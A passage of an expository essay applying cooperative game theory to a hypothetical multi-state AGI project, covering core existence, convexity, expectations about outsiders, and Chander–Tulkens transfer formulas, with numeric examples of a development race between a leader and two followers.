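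Bennett and van Damme point out that with exactly two minor players, the apex player has no special role, because any two of the three players can win. The one-partner game is close to this case once we subtract what each state could get alone, since the three possible pairs then gain 15, 15 and 11.

When the core is empty, what the players will agree to depends on how they bargain. In the procedure Bennett and van Damme study, each player in turn states the payoff it demands for joining any coalition. A coalition can form as soon as it is worth enough to meet its members' demands, and the game ends when it forms. Players left out can't make a counter-offer, so the bargaining doesn't cycle.

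If the apex player moves first against n minor players, it gets (n − 1)/n of the prize and its single partner gets 1/n. With three minor players, the apex player gets two-thirds. If a minor player moves first and there are at least three of them, many outcomes are possible, including a coalition of all the minor players. If players can make credible threats about choices to which they are indifferent, that coalition must divide the prize equally.

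If each state demands these payoffs, every profitable coalition makes just enough to meet its members' demands. In the one-partner game, the corresponding demands are 89.5 for the leader and 7.5 for each follower. Any two states together make enough to meet their demands, but all three don't, since they would need 104.5 and make only 100. If states bargained with such demands in mind, two of them would probably make a deal without the third. A deal between the leader and A would reduce the three states' total payoff only from 100 to 99, but it would leave B with just 2.

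### When each new member adds more

The easy game is convex, so a state never adds less by joining a larger group. Shapley studied convex games in *Cores of Convex Games* (1971). The usual definition is

v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T)

for any two coalitions S and T, where S ∪ T contains everyone in either coalition and S ∩ T contains everyone in both. If the coalitions have no members in common, the last term is zero and the condition is just superadditivity. Convexity is stricter because it also covers coalitions that overlap.

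Every convex game has a core, and Oyama (2023), in lecture notes also called *Cores of Convex Games*, gives a short proof. Suppose the states join one at a time, in any order, and each receives the value it adds when it joins. These shares add up to v(N). When a member of any coalition S joins, the states already there include all the earlier members of S and perhaps others. By convexity, the new member adds at least as much to this group as it would to the earlier members of S alone. Adding this up over the members of S shows that together they receive at least v(S).

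In the easy game, if the leader joins first, then A, then B, they add 80, 8 and 12. The six possible orders give these divisions:

| Order | Leader | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader, A, B | 80 | 8 | 12 |
| Leader, B, A | 80 | 12 | 8 |
| A, leader, B | 86 | 2 | 12 |
| B, leader, A | 86 | 12 | 2 |
| A, B, leader | 94 | 2 | 4 |
| B, A, leader | 94 | 4 | 2 |

Shapley showed that all six divisions are corners of the core, so every other division in the core is a weighted average of them. Their unweighted average is the Shapley value.

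The same method fails in the one-partner game. If the leader joins first, A second and B last, A adds 17 but B adds only 3. The resulting division, (80, 17, 3), gives the leader and B a total of 83, but they could make 97 without A.

A convex game always has a core, but a game can have a core without being convex. The big boss version of the one-partner game has a core even though the second follower adds much less than the first. Convexity would be plausible for an AGI project if partners brought things that were more useful together, such as chips from one and electricity from another, but less plausible if they all brought the same thing and the leader soon had enough.

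### Strong leaders and indispensable leaders

A leader is strong if it can make a lot alone, and it is indispensable if the others can make nothing without it. The leader in the one-partner game is strong but not indispensable, so the followers have a joint alternative that the project doesn't produce enough to match. If the leader were indispensable, the followers would have no such alternative and the game would have a core, although they might get almost nothing in it.

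A core can exist even if the leader isn't indispensable. The easy game has a core, although the followers could make 6 without the leader.

*Links Are Not Enough* applies the idea of indispensability to trade agreements among 80 economies. Two-country agreements can be inconsistent, so its author, Tomohiro Uchiyama, considers adding three-country arrangements that reconcile them. He scores how well the whole network fits together and sets a minimum score as the target. A coalition wins the entire surplus if it can reach the target through arrangements among its own members, and otherwise gets nothing.

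If the other countries can reach the target without a particular country, they could take the whole surplus, so that country must get nothing. If this is true of every country, every share must be zero, but the shares have to add up to the whole surplus, so the core is empty. If some countries are indispensable, every winning coalition contains all of them, and they can divide the surplus among themselves however they like.

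With all 80 economies taking part, the network could reach 0.97. It could still reach 0.97 without Germany or France, but only 0.071 without Ukraine and 0.079 without Costa Rica. Uchiyama attributes these drops to the fact that each of the two countries has trading partners in separate blocs, which no agreement including that country joins together. Across the 80 economies, he finds no correlation between how much the network depends on a country and how many trading partners it has.

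The core therefore depends on how ambitious the target is:

| Target | Indispensable economies | Core |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.071 | None | Empty |
| From 0.071 to 0.079 | Ukraine | Ukraine takes everything |
| 0.29 | 10, including the US, Japan, Jordan and Costa Rica | The 10 share everything |
| 0.5 | 22 | The 22 share everything |

A more ambitious agreement can thus be more stable, because fewer groups can achieve it without the rest. Uchiyama also models bargaining in which a randomly chosen country proposes a deal in each round. If the countries are patient, the indispensable ones end up with equal shares of the surplus. At a target of 0.29, the US would get a tenth, the same as Jordan.

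These results are stark partly because a coalition that misses the target gets nothing, so no country can gain anything by working alone. The leader of an AGI project does have that option, and if it could make 80 alone and the joint project made 100, even an irreplaceable partner could get at most 20.

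## What does a state that walks out expect the others to do?

In the games so far, what the leader could make alone didn't depend on what the other states did after it left, but in a real AGI project it probably would. The others might give up, carry on without the leader or try to stop it, and the leader has to guess which before it can tell whether it would do better by leaving. Depending on that guess, the same project can have many stable divisions or none.

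### A game in which the followers hurt the leader by uniting

Suppose that two followers who join forces take business away from the leader. The numbers are illustrative.

| Who works together | Payoffs | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | Leader 80, A 5, B 5 | 90 |
| A and B | Leader 65, A and B together 25 | 90 |
| The leader and one follower | The pair 85, the other follower 5 | 90 |
| All three | 100 to divide | 100 |

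In this rivalry game, A and B raise their joint payoff from 10 to 25 by uniting, and the leader loses the 15 they gain. Such an effect on the payoff of a state outside the coalition is called an externality.

So v(L) could be 80 or 65. In 1963 Robert Thrall and William Lucas proposed listing a coalition's worth for every way the other players might group themselves, as the table does. But the core is defined by comparing each coalition's share with a single number, so someone has to choose which grouping to use. Abe and Funaki (2018) point out in *The Unbinding Core for Coalitional Form Games* that there are several cores unless the theorist specifies what happens outside the coalition. In *The Core of an Economy With Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, Chander and Tulkens (2006) say this choice had long been "a major unsolved problem" for economies in which many producers supply a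 public good.

### From sabotage to a rival project

The gloomiest guess is that the remaining states will do whatever hurts the departing coalition most, at any cost to themselves. Robert Aumann introduced this alpha assumption around 1960. It makes v(S) the most that S can guarantee itself:

v(S) = max over S's actions of [min over the others' actions of S's total payoff].

If a state walked out of an AGI project, the others would sabotage its data centres or cut off its chip supply, even if this ruined their own industries.

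Aumann's beta assumption reverses the order, so the others commit to their hostile actions first and S then makes its best reply. Suppose a departing state has two data centres worth 10 each and can protect only one, while the others can attack only one. If the state must choose first, the others attack the unprotected centre and the state keeps 10. If the others must choose first, the state protects their target and keeps 20. If each side can choose at random and hide the result, the state keeps 15 on average in either order. *A friendly computable characteristic function* (Reddy and Zaccour, 2014) treats the two assumptions as equivalent when players can make side payments, which is right if they can also randomise.

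Herbert Scarf proved in 1971 that the alpha-core is never empty if payoffs are continuous and quasi-concave (a standard condition on their curvature). He also showed that the beta-core can easily be empty, as Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis recount in *Non-emptiness of the alpha-core* (2025). His theorem applies to players who can't make side payments, and with side payments even the alpha-core can be empty. In the earlier game where any two of three players can make 3/4, the third player can do nothing to stop them, so every assumption about how that player responds gives the same empty core.

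Under the gamma assumption, the remaining states split up and each acts alone in its own interest, while the departing coalition makes its best joint reply. For an AGI project, this means that each remaining state goes back to its own national programme. If a single state leaves, the result is the disagreement equilibrium, in which every state acts alone. Sergiu Hart and Mordecai Kurz studied a similar rule in 1983, in which a coalition dissolves into single players when some of its members withdraw. Chander and Tulkens applied the idea to pollution treaties in the 1990s.

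Chander (2010), in *Cores of games with positive externalities*, describes this behaviour as "noncooperation" but not war. The gamma assumption still allows hostile acts that benefit the state committing them. In the basic version of Root's US–China model, for example, a state leaving a treaty should expect sabotage even under the gamma assumption. Only the alpha and beta assumptions include attacks that leave the attacker worse off.

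Under the stay-together assumption, the remaining states keep acting as one group and maximise their joint payoff. The departing state then faces a rival joint project, which may still have the chips and staff that the members had pooled. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, trace this assumption to Hart and Kurz as well, while Chander (2015), in *A Farsighted Stable Set for Partition Function Games*, credits it to a 2003 paper by Eric Maskin.

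Many authors label the stay-together assumption "delta", but for Reddy and Zaccour, delta means that the outsiders don't react and keep doing what they did in the disagreement equilibrium. They use this assumption because it takes less computation. In a climate model with 16 regions, the gamma assumption requires 65,534 equilibrium calculations, while theirs requires one, plus 65,534 much easier optimisations. The two meanings are easy to mix up. For example, Chakrabarti, Gilles and Mallozzi (2024), in *A Generalised λ-Core Concept for Normal Form Games*, define the delta-core by the stay-together assumption and then cite Reddy and Zaccour's work on when it is non-empty.

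### Expecting the worst makes the core larger

The gamma-core always lies inside the alpha-core. Chander's proof compares what a coalition S can make under each assumption. Under gamma, the remaining states take some set of actions and S replies as well as it can. Under beta, they choose the actions against which S's best reply earns the least, so S can't do better than under gamma. Under alpha, S also has to act before it sees what they do, which can't help it. Therefore

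v(S) under alpha ≤ v(S) under beta ≤ v(S) under gamma.

The joint total v(N) is the same in all three cases, because no state is outside the grand coalition. A division that gives every coalition at least its gamma worth therefore also gives it at least its alpha worth. The stay-together core also lies inside the alpha-core, because the remaining states again take some set of actions and S again makes its best reply.

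The alpha-core is often too large to be useful. Chander's example is a market with two firms. Either firm can flood the market and drive the other's profit to zero, so the alpha-core contains every division of the maximum joint profit in which neither firm makes a loss. But a firm that expected its rival to keep competing for profit would reject most of those divisions.

A coalition can also expect to do better than under gamma if it can commit to its actions first and the remaining states, each acting alone, then have to adapt. This is the lambda assumption of Sergio Currarini and Marco Marini, and Chakrabarti and colleagues give a two-player example in which it leaves the core empty. Either player can make 1/4 by moving first, which leaves the other with nothing. Together they can also make only 1/4, but satisfying both would take 1/2.

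The earlier argument that two states can almost always agree assumed that both could get their solo payoffs at the same time. It doesn't cover this case, because only one state can move first. Two AI powers could be in this position if each expected to get ahead by leaving.

### One project, with and without a core

In the rivalry game, the gamma and stay-together assumptions disagree about only one number.

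| Coalition | Worth if the others split up | Worth if the others stay together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The leader | 80 | 65 |
| One follower | 5 | 5 |
| The leader and one follower | 85 | 85 |
| The two followers | 25 | 25 |
| All three | 100 | 100 |

When two states leave a three-state project, only one remains, so the question of whether the rest stay together doesn't arise. A follower that leaves alone gets 5 whether or not the other two stay together.

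Under the gamma assumption the core is empty, because the leader needs 80 and the two followers together need 25, a total of 105, but the project makes only 100.

Unlike in the earlier three-state games, a shortfall of this kind doesn't mean that the states would make more by separating. Together they make 90 in every arrangement short of full cooperation, so the joint project is always worth 10 more. But the leader gets 80 only if A and B stay apart, and A and B get 25 only if they unite. Each side can have a good reason to leave, although they could never both get what they are hoping for. When outsiders affect one another, a strong solo option can therefore leave even a worthwhile three-state project without a stable division.

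Under the stay-together assumption, the division (70, 15, 15) is in the core. The leader gets 70 and expects only 65 if it leaves. A and B together get 30 and could make only 25 as a pair. The leader and either follower together get 85, exactly what they could make without the other follower. Divisions in the core can give the leader anything from 70 to 75. If the leader got less than 70, at least one follower would get more than 15, and the leader and the other follower could do better by leaving together. If it got more than 75, A and B would leave together.

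All of these shares are below the 80 that the leader would get if nobody cooperated. It accepts them because it expects to face a united rival if it walks out. Its decision therefore turns on how likely it thinks that is. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let a departing coalition attach a probability to each way the others might group themselves, and the method works here too. If the leader thinks that A and B will stay together with probability p, it expects to make

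80(1 − p) + 65p = 80 − 15p

by leaving. The most the project can give it is 75, so the core is non-empty exactly when p is at least one-third. A leader that is 70% sure its partners will fall out with one another can't be satisfied, and one that is 60% sure can.

If the leader expected sabotage, the core would be much larger. Suppose the remaining states, by doing as much damage as they could, could hold the leader alone to 30, a single follower to 0, the two followers together to 5, and the leader with one follower to 60. Under the alpha assumption, the leader's share could then be anywhere from 30 to 95.

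Externalities also weaken some of the earlier general results. In an ordinary superadditive game, the grand coalition always makes the most. *Efficiency in coalition games with externalities* (Hafalir, 2007) shows that this no longer follows when a merger can hurt outsiders, because the outsiders may lose more than the merging coalitions gain. The paper gives a stronger condition, similar to convexity, under which the grand coalition makes the most and a suitably defined core is non-empty. The rivalry game can't meet that condition because its gamma-core is empty, even though full cooperation does make the most.

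How much a state's guess about what the others will do matters depends on how much states care about what happens outside their own coalition. *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* (Bonifacio, Fonseca-Mairena and Neme, 2025) studies players who assume that the partners they abandon will each end up alone and that nobody will regroup afterwards. With these expectations, often no outcome is stable, and players can keep switching partners as they did in the one-partner game.

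They also look at players who care first about who is in their own coalition and only then about how the others are grouped. For such players, more cautious or more optimistic expectations don't change where the switching process ends. The leader in the rivalry game is different, because whether it prefers the project depends on how the others are grouped. If the project offers it 70, it would rather be alone when A and B are apart, since it then gets 80, but not when they are united, since it then gets only 65.

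### Climate treaties work the other way round

Chander (2003), in *The γ-Core and Coalition Formation*, has an example with three identical countries. Each country's output is the square root of its emissions, and every country suffers equally from the emissions of all three. Multiplied by 24 to remove the fractions, the payoffs are:

| Who cuts emissions together | Payoffs |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0 each |
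| Two countries | 3 each, and 9 for the third |
| All three | 8 each |

A country that leaves the full agreement gets 9 if the other two keep cutting emissions together, because it benefits from the cleaner air without making cuts itself. If they stop cooperating, it gets 0. A departing country therefore hopes the others will stay together, unlike the leader in the rivalry game, which hopes they will split up.

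| | Climate example | Rivalry game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving alone, others split up | 0 | 80 |
| Leaving alone, others stay together | 9 | 65 |
| Gamma-core | Contains (8, 8, 8) | Empty |
| Stay-together core | Empty | Contains (70, 15, 15) |

The stay-together core of the climate example is empty because each country would need 9, or 27 in total, and the three make only 24. If outsiders instead freeze their emissions at the disagreement level, as in Reddy and Zaccour's version of delta, (8, 8, 8) is in the core. Whether the game's "delta-core" is empty therefore depends on which definition is used. The alpha-core, which assumes that outsiders do their worst, doesn't rule out any division of the 24, because the example sets no limit on how much a country can pollute and outsiders could therefore inflict unlimited damage.

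The pattern is general. A game has positive externalities if a merger of two coalitions never lowers any other coalition's payoff, and negative externalities if it never raises one. Chander's 2015 paper proves that the stay-together core lies inside the gamma-core when externalities are positive, and that the gamma-core lies inside the stay-together core when they are negative. This is because a coalition is harder to keep in when it can make more by leaving. With positive externalities, it can make more if the others stay together, and with negative externalities, it can make more if they split up.

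One of Chander's examples is close to the rivalry game. Three players can make 15 together, and any pair can make 9. When nobody cooperates, players 1 and 2 get 2 each and player 3 gets 9, but any player facing a united pair gets 1. The gamma-core is empty because player 3 needs 9 and the other two need 9 between them. Under the stay-together assumption, an equal split of 5 each is in the core. A cartel works like the climate example, since a firm outside it gains when the members hold back production to raise prices. In the cartel game in *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* (2024), the gamma-core is never empty, but the stay-together core is empty when there are enough firms.

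(The words "positive" and "negative" can mislead here. Reddy and Zaccour describe the same kind of climate game as one with negative externalities, because pollution harms other countries. In the sense used above its externalities are positive, because cooperation between some countries helps the rest.)

Chander and Tulkens proved that their pollution game always has a non-empty gamma-core by working out an explicit agreement. The gamma assumption is that when some countries leave, the rest break up completely. They defended it partly as a form of pessimism, since in their model a complete break-up is the worst thing that can happen to a country that leaves. In a footnote to his 2003 paper, Chander adds that where externalities are negative, the corresponding assumption is that the others stay together. Anyone applying the climate results to a rivalry over AGI therefore has to choose between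 assuming a break-up and assuming the worst case for the state that leaves.

Bloch and van den Nouweland, in *Expectation formation rules and the core of partition function games*, start from axioms about how departing players should predict the reaction of the rest. The axioms single out two rules: either the others stay grouped as they were, or they regroup in the way that is worst for those who left. In the rivalry game, the leader expects 65 under both rules. In the climate example, a departing country expects 9 under the first rule and 0 under the second.

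Chander also tries to avoid a fixed guess in his 2015 paper. Under what he calls the strong-core, a coalition can object to a division by pointing to any arrangement in which it would do better and no group of two or more would do worse. The leader in the rivalry game can point to the arrangement in which nobody cooperates. It gets 80 there, and there are no groups of two or more, so it still needs at least 80. A and B can point to their own pact, so they still need 25, and the strong-core is empty as well. Chander proves that the strong-core always coincides with the gamma-core when externalities are negative.

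The leader's objection is still open to doubt because it relies on an arrangement that A and B would both want to change. Together they get 10 under that arrangement, and they could get 25 by uniting.

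## How do the Chander–Tulkens transfers keep every group of states in?

The transfers compensate each state for what it gives up by cooperating, and charge it in proportion to the harm it avoids. Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens designed them for pollution treaties. If each unit of pollution always does a country the same amount of harm, the transfers give every group of countries at least as much as it could get by leaving, provided the remaining countries then act separately (the gamma assumption). The transfers can make cooperation worthwhile for a state that would otherwise lose from it.

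### Three ways the states can act

Chander and Tulkens present the model in *A Core-Theoretic Solution for the Design of Cooperative Agreements on Transfrontier Pollution* (1995) and in a fuller 1997 article. Each state i chooses its emissions, pᵢ. More emissions mean more output, gᵢ(pᵢ), but each extra unit adds less than the one before. Every state suffers from total emissions, P, whoever produced them.

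In the simplest case each unit of P does state i a fixed amount of harm, hᵢ. If cᵢ is what the state consumes, its payoff is

cᵢ − hᵢP.

Without transfers, a state consumes exactly its own output. Consumption counts one for one in the payoff, so a transfer takes as much from the state that pays it as it gives to the state that receives it. (The 1995 paper works with costs, adding what each country spends on cutting emissions to the damage it suffers.)

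The model compares three situations, which differ in whose harm a state takes into account:

- In the disagreement equilibrium, each state raises its emissions until the last unit adds only hᵢ to its output. It ignores the harm to everyone else.
- In the efficient outcome, each state stops when its last unit adds H, the sum of hᵢ over all the states.
- If only a coalition S cooperates, its members stop when their last unit adds h(S), the sum of hᵢ over the members of S. Each state outside S still counts only the harm to itself.

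Chander and Tulkens prove in their 1997 article that there is only one disagreement equilibrium and only one efficient set of emissions, however the states divide the output. They also show that when S cooperates, total emissions are never higher than when nobody does, and the outsiders never emit less.

Chander and Tulkens first considered whether a non-cooperative equilibrium could keep every group of states in. A strong Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no coalition could gain by changing its own actions while everyone else's stayed fixed. No such equilibrium exists in this model, because it would have to be efficient and also be the disagreement equilibrium, which is inefficient. They therefore turned to the core.

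### A race between three states

Now let pᵢ be the pace of risky AI development in state i, and let P be the total pace, which puts all the states at risk. Whether AGI really resembles pollution is a separate matter, and these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that

gᵢ(pᵢ) = aᵢpᵢ − pᵢ²/2,

so the last unit of pace adds aᵢ − pᵢ to output. The leader has a = 10 and each follower has a = 8. A unit of total pace does 1 of harm to the leader and 2 to each follower, so H is 5. A payoff of zero is what every state would get if nobody developed AI at all.

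| | Leader | A | B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pace in disagreement | 9 | 6 | 6 | 21 |
| Output in disagreement | 49.5 | 30 | 30 | 109.5 |
| Payoff in disagreement | 28.5 | −12 | −12 | 4.5 |
| Efficient pace | 5 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Output at the efficient pace | 37.5 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 76.5 |
| Payoff without transfers | 26.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | 21.5 |

Slowing down raises the total payoff from 4.5 to 21.5, but it leaves the leader worse off. The leader gives up 12 in output and avoids 10 in harm, because the total pace falls by 10 and each unit of pace does it 1 in harm. The followers each give up 10.5 in output and avoid 20 in harm. If the states can't make transfers, the leader will refuse to slow down. Chander and Tulkens note that without transfers the core of their game is generally empty.

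(The 1997 article also assumes that the very first unit of emissions is infinitely productive. This isn't true here, but the assumption serves only to guarantee that every state emits something, and all three do.)

### The formula

Write dᵢ for a state's pace in disagreement and eᵢ for its efficient pace. G(d) and G(e) are the total outputs at those paces. Chander and Tulkens let each state consume

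cᵢ = gᵢ(dᵢ) − (hᵢ/H) × [G(d) − G(e)].

Each state starts from its disagreement output, as if it had not slowed down. It then bears a share of the total output that all the states have given up. Its share is its marginal harm (the harm that one more unit does to it) divided by the sum of all the states' marginal harms.

In the race, the states give up 109.5 − 76.5 = 33 in output. The leader bears a fifth of this and each follower two-fifths.

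| | Leader | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compensation for its own lost output | 12 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Its share of the total loss of 33 | 6.6 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Net transfer received | 5.4 | −2.7 | −2.7 |
| Payoff with transfers | 31.9 | −5.2 | −5.2 |
| Gain over disagreement | 3.4 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

The followers each pay 2.7, and the leader receives 5.4. Everyone now does better than they would without an agreement. The transfers always add up to zero, so they need no outside money. Chander and Tulkens had earlier proposed an international agency to calculate the transfers and handle the payments.

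With linear harm, the states' gains are always proportional to their marginal harm, here 1 to 2 to 2. State i avoids hᵢ × 10 in harm and pays hᵢ/5 × 33 towards the lost output, so it gains 3.4 × hᵢ.

A and B pay the state doing most of the racing, which some people will find odd. Chander and Tulkens accept that their payments are closer to a "victim pays" principle than to "polluter pays". They chose this design because a treaty has to be voluntary. If the leader had to compensate the followers, it would do better by staying out.

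Why use marginal harm to set the shares? One attraction is that it makes all the states want the same total pace. Suppose they consider some other set of paces, p, with total output G(p) and total pace P, and still share the lost output in the ratio hᵢ/H. The payoff of state i is then a fixed amount plus

(hᵢ/H) × [G(p) − HP].

The part in square brackets is the total payoff of all the states. Each state gets a fixed fraction of any change in this total, so they all prefer the plan that makes it largest, which here has a total pace of 11. If each paid a third of the lost output instead, the leader would prefer a total pace of 17 and the followers 8. Chander and Tulkens compare the states' shared preference under fixed fractions to a ratio equilibrium, an older idea for funding public goods in which each member pays a fixed share of the cost and all then want the same amount.

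If all the states are identical, each one's compensation equals its charge, so no state makes a net payment and the division is equal. In Chander's climate example with three identical countries, the core contains (9, 8, 7) as well as the equal division, (8, 8, 8). Chander and Tulkens's claim that only the equal division is in the core is therefore too strong.

### Checking every coalition

If the leader and A leave together, each takes account of the harm to both, which is 1 + 2 = 3 per unit of pace. The leader slows from 9 to 7 and A from 6 to 5, while B stays at 6, so the total pace is 18. The pair produces 45.5 + 27.5 = 73 and suffers 3 × 18 = 54 in harm, which leaves 19.

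If A and B leave together, each slows to 4 and the leader stays at 9. The pair produces 48 and suffers 4 × 17 = 68 in harm, so it gets −20.

| Coalition | Worth on its own | Receives with transfers | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader | 28.5 | 31.9 | 3.4 |
| A | −12 | −5.2 | 6.8 |
| B | −12 | −5.2 | 6.8 |
| Leader and A | 19 | 26.7 | 7.7 |
| Leader and B | 19 | 26.7 | 7.7 |
| A and B | −20 | −10.4 | 9.6 |
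| All three | 21.5 | 21.5 | 0 |

The division is in the gamma-core, and no margin is especially tight. Many other divisions are in it too, with the leader getting anything from 28.5 to 41.5, and the formula puts the leader fairly near the bottom of that range. A total payment of 2 would have been enough to keep the leader in, and the followers could pay up to 15 before they would do better as a pair.

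For Chander and Tulkens, the main point of the result is that when a coalition leaves, the states outside it only have to go back to pursuing their separate interests and don't have to punish it.

### The proof when harm is linear

The 1995 paper proves the result by contradiction. If some coalition S could do better by leaving, the states could share out more than the most they can make.

When S leaves, each outsider stays at its disagreement pace, because its best pace depends only on its own output and its own hᵢ, neither of which has changed. The members of S slow down, but usually not to the efficient pace, because they ignore the harm to outsiders. Let s be the resulting paces, with total output G(s) and total pace P(s).

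Next, construct a second division. All the states go to the efficient pace, as in the original agreement, but the transfers start from the breakaway paces instead of the disagreement paces. State i consumes

gᵢ(sᵢ) − (hᵢ/H) × [G(s) − G(e)].

These amounts add up to G(e), so the second division also shares out exactly what the states make at the efficient pace.

The members of S do at least as well under the second division as they would by leaving. Moving them from the breakaway outcome to this division raises their joint payoff by

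(h(S)/H) × {[G(e) − HP(e)] − [G(s) − HP(s)]}.

The part in curly brackets is the efficient total payoff minus the total payoff after the breakaway. It can't be negative, because the efficient paces give the highest possible total.

The outsiders do at least as well under the second division as under the original formula. Their starting output is the same in both, since they didn't change pace when S left. But they help cover a smaller total loss, because S has already given up some of its output in the breakaway outcome and the second division doesn't compensate it for that.

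If S could get more by leaving than under the original formula, the second division would therefore give S more than the original does and the outsiders at least as much, so its total would be larger. But both divisions share out the same efficient payoff, so S cannot get more by leaving.

For the leader and A, the steps look like this:

| | Leader and A | B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The pair leaves | 19 | −6 | 13 |
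| Second division | 24.1 | −2.6 | 21.5 |
| Original formula | 26.7 | −5.2 | 21.5 |

Moving from the first row to the second raises the total by 8.5. The pair bears three-fifths of the harm, so it gets three-fifths of this gain, or 5.1. B is 2.6 worse off under the original formula than under the second division, so the pair is 2.6 better off. Together, these two gains make up the pair's margin of 7.7.

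### When harm isn't linear

This proof depends on harm being linear. If each additional unit does more harm than the last, a slowdown by S makes the next unit less harmful to the outsiders too, so they may speed up and raise their output. The comparison between the second division and the original then no longer follows.

Chander and Tulkens defend the assumption of linear harm on practical grounds. Damage is hard to estimate, and negotiators can approach the efficient outcome in a series of small steps, each needing only local information. A straight line approximates harm reasonably well over one small step, even if its slope changes later.

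They also prove a theorem that allows harm to be nonlinear and to differ from country to country. It requires all countries to have the same technology, so that equal cuts in emissions cost them the same. Each country's share in the formula then depends on its marginal harm at the efficient outcome. This theorem doesn't apply to the race above, because the leader gets more output than a follower from the same pace.

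If neither condition holds, the formula can fail. Here is an illustration with different states from those in the race:

- The leader again has a = 10 but now suffers harm of P²/2.
- A has a = 6 and suffers no harm.
- B has no AI programme of its own and suffers harm of P²/20.

Without an agreement, A races at a pace of 6. The leader finds the total pace so dangerous that it holds its own, more productive programme to 2. If all three cooperate, A slows to 0.5 and the leader speeds up to 4.5. The total pace falls from 8 to 5, but total output rises from 36 to 37.75.

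The formula normally divides a loss in output, but now it has an increase to divide. B bears one-eleventh of the marginal harm, so it receives 0.16 of the increase. The leader and A together get a payoff of 25.09. They could get 25.33 by leaving together, since most of the benefit comes from moving development from A to the leader, which doesn't require B.

The core still isn't empty. If B paid the pair 0.1 instead of receiving 0.16, the leader and A would have no reason to leave, and B would still be much better off than in disagreement. (B could have a very small programme, as the model strictly requires, and the result would be the same.)

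### Showing that a core exists without finding a division

In *On the existence of a cooperative solution for a coalitional game*, Helm (2001) avoids the limits of the formula by showing that the game is balanced, which means its core can't be empty. He needs only the standard convexity assumptions that output has diminishing returns and that additional emissions do at least as much harm as earlier ones. Harm doesn't have to be linear, and countries can have different technologies.

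Balancedness is more general, but it doesn't determine whom negotiators should pay. Where the Chander–Tulkens formula fails, they would have to look for a division another way, for example by solving the budget problem that tests whether a core exists. The result also doesn't pick out a single division, though Tulkens (2014) observes in *Internal vs. core coalitional stability in the environmental externality game* that nobody is looking for uniqueness here.

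Stamatopoulos (2018), in *On the gamma-core of asymmetric aggregative games*, extends Helm's argument beyond pollution. "Aggregative" means that a player's payoff depends only on its own action and the sum of everyone's actions. "Asymmetric" means that the players can differ, which is essential if one state is ahead. His main conditions are:

- A player's gain from increasing its own action shrinks as that action grows, and also as the total grows.
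- A higher total either hurts every player or benefits every player.

Stamatopoulos also assumes smooth payoffs and equilibria in which no player is at the limit of what it can do. Strictly speaking, the first condition excludes linear harm, which Chander and Tulkens had already covered. The proof also relies on concave payoffs. Stamatopoulos infers concavity from the first condition, but a payoff can meet that condition without being concave, so concavity is an extra assumption.

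His examples include competing firms that choose how much to sell (a higher total hurts everyone by lowering the price) and countries that contribute to a public good (a higher total helps everyone). His theorem does not cover a technology whose spread hurts some states and benefits others, and he leaves such cases to later work.

His argument uses the timetables from the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, in which states divide the year among coalitions. In one such timetable, each of the three pairs of states in the race runs for half the year. The pairs would make 19, 19 and −20 over a full year, so together they make 1/2 × 18 = 9.

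Suppose each state runs all year at the average pace it would keep in its coalitions. The leader's pace is 7 in both of its pairs, so it averages 7. Each follower runs at 5 with the leader and 4 with the other follower, so it averages 4.5. The total pace is 16.

This is less than the average total any state would face in its own coalitions, which is 18 for the leader and 17.5 for each follower. Those averages are higher because the coalitions also have outsiders, who race faster than members. When the leader works with A, for example, B runs at 6, above the 4.5 it averages as a member.

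Each state is better off under the averaged plan because it faces a lower total pace, and because diminishing returns make a steady average pace at least as productive as alternating between a faster and a slower one. In the race, the averaged plan has a total payoff of 17.25, compared with 9 for the timetable. The three states together can choose the averaged plan or a better one, so v(N) is at least 17.25 (its actual value is 21.5). The same reasoning works for every timetable, so the game is balanced.

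All these results use the gamma assumption. *On the core of economies with multilateral environmental externalities* (Stamatopoulos, 2021) relaxes it by using probabilities, much as in the rivalry game. This could matter in the race, because if the leader left and A and B went on cooperating, the leader would get 32.5, slightly more than the 31.9 that the formula offers. It would gain by leaving if it thought A and B were more than 85% likely to go on cooperating. An extra payment of 0.6 would keep it in even if it was certain that they would.

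### A leader that isn't much afraid

The formula compensates a state for slowing down even if the race doesn't harm it, but gives the state a share of the gains only to the extent that the race does harm it. The next table varies the harm that each unit of total pace does to the leader and keeps the rest of the example the same.

| Harm to the leader per unit | Leader's pace, before and after | Leader's lost output | Transfer to the leader | Leader's gain | Each follower's gain |
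| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8 to 4 | 16 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 9 to 5 | 12 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 to 5.5 | 10 | 7.1 | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| 0 | 10 to 6 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 6 |

A leader that fears the race less receives a larger transfer but gains less overall. If the race does it no harm, the transfer exactly covers its lost output and leaves it with the 50 it started with. Chander and Tulkens point this out for a country that doesn't suffer from the pollution, "or would allege not to".

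One problem with the formula is that negotiators need to know every state's output and harm functions, and the states themselves have to supply much of that information. Suppose each unit of pace really does the leader 1 of harm, but the leader convinces the followers that its harm is zero. The followers would compensate it fully for slowing to 6, and would themselves slow only to 4. The leader would consume 50 and suffer 14 in harm, for a payoff of 36 instead of 31.9. Each follower would get −8 instead of −5.2.

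The followers could check the leader's claim against its behaviour. Without an agreement, a state's last unit of pace adds as much output as the harm it does to that state, so a leader running at 9 reveals that its harm is 1. Economists studying acid rain used the costs of cutting emissions to calibrate damage, and Chander and Tulkens also suggest inspections and audits. But the leader could run at 10 before the talks to support its claim, and in this example it would lose only 0.5 by doing so.

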